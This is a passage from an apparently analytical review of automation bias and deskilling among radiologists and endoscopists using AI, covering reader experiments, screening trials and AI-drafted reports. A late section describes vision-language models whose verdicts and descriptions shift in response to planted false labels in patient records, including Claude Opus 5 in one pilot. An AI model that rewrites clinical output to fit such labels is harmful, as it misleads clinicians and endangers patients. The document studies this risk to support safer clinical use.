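That balance wouldn't hold in a clinic. Kim and colleagues chose half of the scans because the software had correctly marked an aneurysm, so we can learn little from the test about aneurysms that the software misses. Aneurysms are also much rarer in practice, with an estimated prevalence of 2%. If the software marked all 20 aneurysms among 1,000 patients and put a false mark on 10% of the other 980, it would lead to about six more detections and 39 more follow-up scans at the residents' rates. Most readers in the study might accept the extra scans, since they considered a missed aneurysm much worse than a false alarm.

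Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up on an AI finding even if they doubted it. An AI suggestion can therefore lead to an unnecessary scan without changing what the radiologist believes about the image, and recording only the diagnosis in an experiment would not capture this effect.

### Cancers that the software missed

A false mark gives the reader something to check, but when software misses a cancer, the reader has to find it without help and may search less carefully because the software found nothing there. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in *Automation bias in action* with ten breast-screening readers from England's NHS programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience.

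The readers first assessed 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they assessed them again with commercial software from Lunit. Taib and colleagues had chosen the set so that the software missed the cancer in 14 cases and put false marks on 14 normal mammograms. The software correctly marked 26 other cancers and left six normal mammograms unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

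However, the readers did better with AI on the normal mammograms with false marks. Their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from three of the 14 mammograms correctly judged normal to five or six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, in which six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area when reading without AI and two did when reading with it.

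One possible reason the false marks reduced false alarms is that they came with scores. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, and the three marks on that mammogram had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Taib and colleagues counted the case as a false positive, but a reader who was already worried about an area might have taken a score of 10 as a sign that it was probably harmless.

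Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to call any mammogram suspicious in the second round. This shift in their decision criterion would explain both the missed cancers and the drop in false alarms. The AI could have caused it, but so could familiarity with the test, because every reader did the unaided round first. The 26 correctly marked cancers could help separate a general reluctance to recall women from reliance on the marks, because only the reluctance would make readers miss more of them.

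The eye-tracking results fit the idea that readers searched less carefully, but the changes were small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. A 6% reduction seems unlikely to account for a loss of nearly half their detections. Some readers may have looked directly at the cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. (Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Taib's abstract gives this result for the false marks, but AuntMinnie assigns it to the missed cancers.)

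In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane contrasts this experiment with one published a week later, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. He describes the two results as opposite and attributes the difference to the person using the AI. But Taib's 32-point drop applies only to cancers the software missed. The same readers could miss more of those cancers when using AI and still find more cancers overall.

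For example, suppose that 40 of 10,000 women screened have cancer and the software misses four of them. If the readers' detection rate for those four fell by 32 points, they would miss 1.3 more cancers. They could make up for this by finding 1.3 more of the other 36, an improvement of less than 4 points. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) suggests that such an improvement is realistic. Its readers assessed 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better at telling which had cancer when they used a commercial AI system.

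RSNA (2025) reported that the AI in that experiment helped readers focus more on suspicious areas. This is useful when the software marks the right areas, but it could also make readers less likely to find a cancer the software did not mark.

### Why residents changed their grades

Cîrlig's experiment used 112 consecutive examinations, so the software erred as often as it normally would for those patients. The ten residents first graded 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with their original grades and the output of BreastView, a commercial system, and could revise their grades.

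They changed 216 of 2,230 grades, or 9.7%. Of these changes, 131 moved closer to the experts' grade and 80 moved further away, while five made no difference. Exact agreement with the experts hardly changed, rising from 46.6% to 47.6%. But the share of breasts needing a suspicious grade that actually received one rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no increase in false alarms. (The experts' opinion was the reference for both figures, not a biopsy.)

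The changes usually followed the AI's output. When the AI reported high suspicion, the residents raised 63 grades and lowered three. When it found nothing, they lowered 67 and raised 12. They were also much more likely to change grades they had been unsure about, revising 27.0% of those given with a confidence of two out of five but only 3.6% of those given with a confidence of five.

Cîrlig and colleagues asked the residents why they changed each grade. For 37% of the changed grades, the residents said the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked. For 32%, they said they trusted the AI over their first judgment, and for the remaining 31% the reason was something else or unclear. The first reason describes the AI directing a reader to visible evidence, and the second describes deference. The deference may still have been justified if enough of those changes brought the grade closer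 to the experts' grade.

In another 325 readings, the residents changed only their confidence, and they gave trust in the AI as the reason 83% of the time. The available answers may have inflated this figure, since none covered feeling more certain because the AI agreed. The closest was probably "trust in AI over initial judgment".

Some of these changes would have happened without any AI, because radiologists often grade an image differently on a second reading. Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that reread the images without AI. Showing the residents their original grades probably reduced the number of changes by encouraging them to keep their first answer.

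### How radiologists weigh an AI's probability

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists combine AI predictions with their own reading. They asked radiologists for the probability that a patient had a given abnormality, and varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probability, both or neither. The economists did not plant wrong suggestions. The data cover 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses them.

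The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same X-rays.

The second mistake is less obvious than the first. In the bell-curve model, let *d* be the number of standard deviations by which a source of evidence separates diseased patients from healthy ones, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the radiologist's errors and the AI's. The best weight for the radiologist's own reading is:

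(*d* of the radiologist − *ρ* × *d* of the AI) / (1 − *ρ*²)

The AI's weight uses the same formula with the two values of *d* swapped. If *d* is 1 for the radiologist and 1.5 for the AI, these are also the best weights when their errors are independent. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are 0.33 for the radiologist and 1.33 for the AI, because most of what the radiologist sees is already in the AI's prediction. A radiologist who ignores this overlap gives their own reading three times the best weight. In this example, both mistakes keep the final answer too close to the radiologist's first impression.

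Radiologists who give AI too little weight can still be misled by it. If the AI wrongly flags a healthy patient, a radiologist may raise their estimate of disease by less than the AI's accuracy justifies, but the estimate still gets worse. In an experiment that measures only the effect of wrong suggestions, this will appear as harm from AI, even though the radiologist was too sceptical of it in general.

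Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to have either a radiologist or the AI read each case alone than to have a radiologist read it with AI assistance. That conclusion holds only if the AI is accurate enough to read some cases alone. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI too little weight, in an experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability.

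*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared cases in which either an AI or a human gave the first opinion and a human gave the second. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. The readers may have distrusted the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot than a colleague's.

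### Novices and experts

Wrong suggestions affected novices more than experts in both Dratsch's and Kim's experiments. But Dratsch had only five very experienced readers and Kim had three in each group, so one unusually cautious or trusting reader could noticeably change a group's result.

Experience with the specific task seems to matter more than general experience in radiology. Dratsch's middle group averaged 5.4 years of experience overall, according to AuntMinnie, but only 13 months with mammograms. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, they did only 5 points better than the inexperienced group and 21 points worse than the experts.

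Novices should follow an accurate system more often than experts do, because their own readings are less reliable. A larger effect on novices therefore doesn't by itself show a larger bias. Novices also stand to gain more from correct suggestions, as Kim's residents did when the software marked real aneurysms.

Experts are not immune either. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and they still lost nearly half of their detections on the missed cancers. Roy and colleagues cite an older analysis by Povyakalo and others, in which an earlier generation of detection software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cases apart and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. Skilled readers find more subtle cancers unaided, so they have more to lose if they start relying on software that misses them. (If the analysis ranked the readers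 by their unaided results in the same test, chance would also make the best ones appear to get worse.)

The type of error may explain why experience protected readers in some experiments but not others. Kim's neuroradiologists could look at a marked vessel and recognise a harmless loop. Taib's experts also handled false marks well, but they had no particular place to check when a cancer was unmarked. Dratsch's experts had to choose between neighbouring categories on a scale of suspicion, and even a careful second look may not show which is right. Sánchez suggests that AI output is most helpful when a clinician can check it easily, though he calls this an untested hypothesis.

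### Why the effects differ so much

Much of the variation comes from the experiments using different comparisons. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, recorded each participant's answer before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

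| Study | AI error | Compared with | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong category | Other mammograms with right suggestions | −60, −57 and −37 points in correct grades, from least to most experienced |
| Kim and colleagues | False mark | The same scans without AI | −40, −13 and 0 points in confident dismissals, from least to most experienced |
| Taib and colleagues | Missed cancer | The same mammograms without AI | −32 points in sensitivity |
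| Taib and colleagues | False mark | The same mammograms without AI | +18 points in specificity |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | Wrong verdict | The participant's own earlier answer | −4.8 points in accuracy overall, −9.6 for students |

The 60-point effect in Dratsch's study combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Measured the same way, the effect on the radiography students would be about 23 points (13.0 + 9.6), if the two sets of images were equally difficult to begin with. The remaining gap may be because the students had already committed to an answer when they saw the AI's, while Dratsch's readers saw the suggestion as they formed their opinion.

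The number of possible answers matters too. A slight shift in judgment may leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged but can change a BI-RADS grade and make it count as wrong, even if the patient would receive the same care.

Researchers can also make a system seem more trustworthy than it is. Dratsch's readers saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and Kim's saw five correct examples. Such a start may be realistic for a good product, but the error rate then rose to 30% in Dratsch's experiment and 50% in Kim's, and readers had little time to notice the change and adjust.

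An experiment with real software is still unrealistic if the researchers select cases on which the software fails. Such cases tend to be difficult for people too. Even without AI, Taib's readers wrongly judged 11 of the 14 normal mammograms that the software had falsely marked to be suspicious. Sánchez therefore treats Dratsch's and Taib's results as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to AI errors, not as estimates of the effect in routine screening.

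The effect could be smaller in routine screening, because readers may take more care with patients than in an experiment, where mistakes harm nobody. It could also be larger, because radiologists who rarely see cancer may be more easily reassured by an unmarked mammogram. Two-thirds of Taib's mammograms showed cancer, while only about 0.4% of women in a North American screening programme have it. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, as saying that readers miss more cases as a disease becomes rarer.

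Readers in a clinic also have months to learn how often a system is wrong, whereas those in Taib's study had little experience with AI. But what they learn can go out of date. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

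## Trials and records from clinics that use AI

Mammography has the longest record of radiologists working with detection software every day. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

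### CAD in American clinics

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it between 2003 and 2009. The study used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with cancer within the following year.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
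|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the same 107 radiologists | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Smaller US comparisons had also found no improvement, but they covered the years when radiologists were still learning to use CAD. Lehman and colleagues excluded each radiologist's first year of using it and still found no benefit.

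The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD had about half the odds of catching a cancer when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). Differences in skill between radiologists can't explain this, because each one was compared with themselves. But they used CAD at some sites and not at others, and the sites may have differed. They also read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, those would have included about 230 cancers, so the six-point gap in the share of cancers caught depends on about 15 of them. Lehman and colleagues also advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup.

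The registry data do not show which cancers CAD had marked. Radiologists may have missed some because the software left them unmarked, or because they had become too used to dismissing its marks. Lehman and colleagues estimate that even if CAD revealed one extra cancer per 1,000 women, radiologists would have to reject 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) was a British follow-up to a trial in which 50 film readers assessed 180 mammograms with and without CAD, and average performance hardly changed. The researchers assembled a harder set of 60 mammograms, including 30 cancer cases. CAD had failed to mark the cancer in 20 of those 30. Twenty readers from the trial assessed the set with CAD, and 19 other readers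 assessed it without.

| Correct decisions | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct mark | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| Normal mammograms with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal mammograms with no mark | 94% | 88% |

Automation bias could explain the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers, but so could a stricter criterion for recall in the CAD group. That group recalled fewer women in every row, including those whose cancers had a correct mark. The groups weren't randomised, and twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without.

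In the bell-curve model, a criterion stricter by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations would explain every row except the unmarked cancers, where the shift was about 0.7. Roughly half of that shift may therefore reflect the choice of readers, and the rest looks like an effect of the missing mark.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched less carefully when they saw no mark, while others noticed an abnormality but were reassured by the lack of a mark. That reassurance could be reasonable with a sensitive system like the one these readers had used in the earlier trial. Nobody told them that CAD had missed far more cancers in the new set. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

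Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. In this analysis, which Roy and colleagues cite, CAD helped most readers slightly but made the six best miss more cancers. The gain was on the 45 easier cancers and the loss on the 15 harder ones.

Chance may explain part of the loss, because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing the pattern and ranked readers by their unaided results in the same trial. Without CAD, the six caught 40% of the harder cancers, while readers as a whole caught about 31%. If that lead was luck, it would account for about 10 points of the 14.5-point loss. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this unlikely because a reader's overall ranking was only weakly related to sensitivity.

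They also found, without relying on a ranking of the readers, that CAD correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones, so it helped least with the cancers readers most needed help finding.

### The Swedish randomised trial

The MASAI trial tested a modern AI system by randomly assigning women in Sweden's screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The system gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also had the AI's output as decision support.

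Sánchez reports that at the interim analysis of 80,033 women, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. False positives were 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later results, in which the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

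The most relevant outcome for automation bias is the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram that did not lead to a diagnosis. A cancer that the AI scores low and the radiologist then overlooks may turn up later as an interval cancer. The rate was 12% lower with AI. This reduction was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. The trial's detection rates and sensitivities imply about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.8 without.

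This is good evidence that the whole arrangement is at least as safe as standard reading. But MASAI changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so it can't isolate how radiologists responded to the AI's mistakes. In Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10. In an arrangement like MASAI's, only one radiologist would have read each of the other 13%, with a lower score attached. Researchers could measure the effect of that score by running the AI on the control group's mammograms afterwards and comparing the low-scoring cancers in each group.

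AI can also contribute without influencing a radiologist's first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists read examinations without seeing the AI results. Examinations above a set AI score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected them. One radiologist and the AI together detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists.

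### "Normal" tags and safety-net alerts in Germany

PRAIM, the largest of these studies, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe software that labels the least and most suspicious examinations at different points in the reading:

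1. The software scores every examination before anyone reads it.
2. It puts a "normal" tag on the least suspicious examinations, about 60% of the total. Radiologists who use the AI viewer see the tag in the worklist before they open the images.
3. The radiologist reads the examination. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the viewer shows nothing unless the radiologist judges the examination unsuspicious. It then displays an alert and marks the area.
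4. The radiologist looks again and accepts or rejects the alert.
5. Two radiologists read every examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman.

The remaining examinations, nearly 40%, carry no tag and trigger no alert. A "normal" tag can anchor the first reading of a particular scan, but an alert can't because it appears only after that reading. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that "normal" tags "may exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls.

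After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant by itself.

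PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose a viewer for each examination, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted their report through the AI viewer. Some radiologists read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because their usual software had better tools for suspicious cases. This put more cancers in the control group, so Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis to adjust for the AI's classification and the pair of readers. Some of the team worked for Vara, which makes the AI software.

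#### What radiologists did with the alerts

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough to trigger an alert. The viewer displayed the alert only for the 2,233 that the radiologist had judged unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the displayed alerts (48%) and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts resulted in 541 recalls, of which 204 (38%) led to a cancer diagnosis, about twice the usual share.

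Those 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the whole adjusted gain. Eisemann and colleagues say that the radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That is probably true of most, but the second reader might have caught some. A radiologist who knows that an alert will follow may also take less care over the first reading, and so need the alert to find cancers they would have found without AI.

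Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejections were mistakes. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check them against cancers diagnosed over the next two to three years.

#### What they did with the tags

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds on safety-net examinations. The study couldn't record times in the control group, so we don't know how much the tag sped up reading. Scans that software classifies as normal are probably quick to read even without a tag.

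Some extra speed would be justified, because the tag was strong evidence that a scan had no detectable cancer. The software also classified the control group's scans, but did not display the results in the ordinary viewers. In that group, the tag was about 26 times as common on scans without a detected cancer as on scans with one. Cancer was detected in about 2 in 10,000 tagged scans, compared with about 60 in 10,000 scans overall.

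The published counts also allow a rough comparison of decisions about tagged scans in the two groups.

| Per 10,000 examinations | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal": sent to consensus conference | 519 | 509 |
| Tagged "normal": recalled | 123 | 108 |
| Tagged "normal": cancer found | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Not tagged: cancer found | 157 | 125 |

Radiologists found fewer cancers among tagged scans in the AI group, which is consistent with the tag making them less careful. But there were only 20 cancers in one group and 25 in the other, and the difference is of borderline statistical significance. The choice of viewer could also explain the difference. If a radiologist spotted something on a tagged scan and submitted the report through the ordinary viewer to make the consensus conference easier, that cancer could have been counted in the control group.

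The first two rows don't suggest that readers deferred much to the AI. If readers had simply trusted the tags, they should have sent fewer tagged scans to the consensus conference, and they didn't. But this isn't decisive, because for 59% of women in the AI group only one of the two readers used the AI viewer. The other reader saw no tag, and one suspicious reader was enough to call a conference.

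Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the gain in detection would have fallen from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a similar calculation from Norway, where AI triage would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. Neither calculation counts cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

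### Better averages can hide automation bias

In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among scans the AI had tagged as normal, 16 fewer than the 36 expected at the control group's rate. Among untagged scans, they found 1,659 cancers, 332 more than the 1,327 expected at the control group's rate. These figures take no account of who read the scans, so they are cruder than the published analysis. Even if automation bias caused the entire shortfall in tagged scans, the gain in untagged scans was large enough to improve the average a great deal.

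A trial that reports only total detection therefore can't rule out automation bias. Even if total detection improves, the harm from that bias matters because it falls on particular patients, and a clinic may be able to prevent it without losing the improvement.

### Agreement in clinical records

Hospitals that use AI to flag brain haemorrhages, blood clots in the lungs or fractures can compare its output with clinicians' signed reports. High agreement does not necessarily mean that the clinicians deferred to the AI, because two accurate readers will usually agree even if neither has seen the other's opinion.

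In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 head CT scans show a haemorrhage. The AI has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A radiologist who never sees its output has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 933 scans.

Now suppose that the radiologist sees the AI's output and trusts its negative results too much. She misses three of the ten haemorrhages that the AI misses, instead of an average of 0.5. This sixfold increase raises the agreement rate only from 93.3% to 93.5%.

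The records may not show those misses. If a hospital treats the signed report as the truth, a haemorrhage that both the AI and the radiologist missed counts as a correct negative. Finding the miss requires separate evidence, such as a later scan or a second reading by someone who hasn't seen the AI result. Misses are easier to find in breast screening because cancer registries eventually reveal many of them.

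Agreement rates also depend on which cases the hospital counts. PRAIM's radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, but the figure rises to 71% if agreement includes the other 1,726 suspicious examinations, which they had flagged before any alert appeared. Neither percentage measures bias, because either accepting or rejecting an alert may be good judgment.

A hospital could measure bias more directly by running the AI on every scan and hiding its output from radiologists for a random portion. It could then take the scans where later evidence proved the AI wrong and compare the error rates of radiologists who saw the output with those of radiologists who didn't, and any difference would be an effect of the output.

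### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects decisions while the AI is in use. Deskilling, or loss of skill, would appear when a clinician used to AI has to work without it. A radiologist could defer too much to AI and still read scans well unaided, and one who had lost skill could be right to defer. To detect deskilling, researchers need to compare clinicians' unaided work before and after a period of using AI.

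Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI for detecting polyps, then performed colonoscopies with or without it, depending on the date. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced.

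Before their clinics began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients, compared with 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) is larger than chance would easily explain.

It is harder to say that AI caused the drop, because the study had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same six months. Anything else that changed during that time could be responsible. The patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The endoscopists were also much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, including those with and without AI. Tired or hurried endoscopists find fewer adenomas whatever equipment they use.

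The colonoscopies with AI make such explanations more plausible. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 22.4% of those without AI in the same period and 28.4% before AI was available. If the patients and working conditions stayed the same, the endoscopists must have lost so much skill in three months that the AI couldn't make up for it. That seems fast for people who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

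A temporary change in habits could happen faster. An endoscopist who is used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively on a day without the software, but could recover quickly after noticing the lapse. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then have both groups work without it long enough to see whether any gap between them closes.

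## How a model's shift could reach a clinical decision

A false label can harm a patient through an AI system only if the label enters the record, the model changes its output because of it, someone sees and accepts that output, and the patient's care or an insurer's payment changes as a result. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but on different tasks and with different people. None of the studies described so far follows one label from the record to a patient.

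| Link | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A label enters the record | Chiu and colleagues wrote the labels themselves | How often real records carry such lines, and how often they are false |
| The model changes its output | 17 vision-language models, judging images real or fake | The same test on draft reports and triage |
| A person sees the output | Descriptions of hospital software | How often anyone sees a verdict on authenticity |
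| The person accepts or rejects it | Radiologists given wrong grades, false marks or no mark on a cancer | Their response to a wrong verdict on authenticity |
| Care or payment changes | Trials of whole AI systems in screening and stroke care | The effect of an error that a label caused |

Which gaps matter most depends on what the model is used for. It might draft a report, decide which scans a radiologist reads first, or check the images in an insurance claim.

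### Draft reports

Some radiologists already work from AI drafts. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a model that drafted reports for all plain X-rays at one institution between November 2023 and April 2024.

A label might lead the model to add a sentence to its draft doubting that the image is genuine, which a radiologist would probably notice. It might also lead the model to describe the image differently, as Claude Opus 5 did after a false finding in the pilot by Roy and colleagues. This second change would be harder to catch because the altered sentence looks like any other. Chiu and colleagues asked for a checklist and a verdict rather than a report, so we don't know how often an origin label would change a draft in this way.

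A wrong sentence in an AI draft can reach the signed report if the radiologist doesn't edit carefully. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested this with one board-certified radiologist, two residents and 20 chest CT scans. The readers worked from a standard template for half the scans and from a GPT-4 draft for the other half. In half the cases, the researchers had planted one to three errors in the draft, such as an invented finding or a missing one. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

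AI drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. Reports that began as AI drafts averaged 0.27 significant errors, compared with 0.38 for those that began as templates, but that difference could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a range from 0.45 fewer errors per report with AI drafts to 0.23 more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a meaningful increase in errors.

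Acosta and colleagues don't report how many planted errors remained in the final reports, but they give an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report, or about eight across 30 reports. If about half of those reports began with a flawed draft, the readers received between 15 and 45 planted errors, and at most eight of them remained as clinically significant errors. That is fairly reassuring, although some of the planted errors may have been too minor to count.

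The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct, which made invented findings easy to catch but didn't help with missing ones. The template used for comparison described a normal chest, which was wrong whenever the patient had a disease, so readers had to correct pre-written text in both conditions.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied draft reports from a vision-language model for 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray separately, one with a draft and one without. The drafts cut the average time from 148 to 121 seconds and raised the average quality score from 4.12 to 4.36. Scores also varied less with drafts, which suggests fewer poor reports. A senior radiologist revised and finalised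 every report, which gave the hospital another chance to catch mistakes. But average quality can rise even if some of the model's errors get through.

In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, radiologists using DeepSeek-R1 changed 128 of 500 diagnostic impressions, 104 correctly and 24 wrongly. Another 362 were right both with and without the AI. If the 24 were originally right, the AI's help turned about 6% of the correct impressions (24 of 386) into wrong ones. The model worked from written findings, so this result concerns its reasoning rather than its reading of the scan.

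Editing may become less thorough with practice. In an experiment with five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays, the radiologists approved a considerably larger share of AI drafts without changes as time went on, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers saw this as growing confidence. If the later drafts were no better than the earlier ones, it could also mean that the radiologists were checking less or had stopped correcting style.

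Even people who are looking for errors miss some. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 reports that contained deliberate mistakes, such as omissions and left-right confusions. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the mistakes, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. In emergency radiology reports, Shen (2026) found that two residents caught only 25% and 50% of critical omissions. Errors could be even harder to catch in a draft that a model has rewritten to fit a label, because the draft may contain no contradictions and the radiologist would have to compare it with the image.

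### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers planted no errors, but GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong in four to seven of the cases, depending on the format.

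| GPT-4's advice | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Radiologists who gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |

(The ranges separate wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation from those with an incorrect one.)

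Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot a wrong answer. Their figures show this advantage over the list but not over the single diagnosis, which radiologists rejected at least as often when it was wrong. Some of the radiologists' errors that matched GPT-4's must also be ones they would have made anyway, since a case that GPT-4 gets wrong may be hard for people too. GPT-4 also erred on different numbers of cases in each format, so the formats can't be compared cleanly.

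Other experiments also give little reason to expect explanations to protect clinicians from a model's errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which predictions from a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, not a significant improvement. This is especially relevant because a model that responds to a label also errs systematically. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed better with a model's help, but biased answers removed much of the gain, and showing more of the model's reasoning didn't restore it.

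*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations in three cases contained deliberate errors. Those physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

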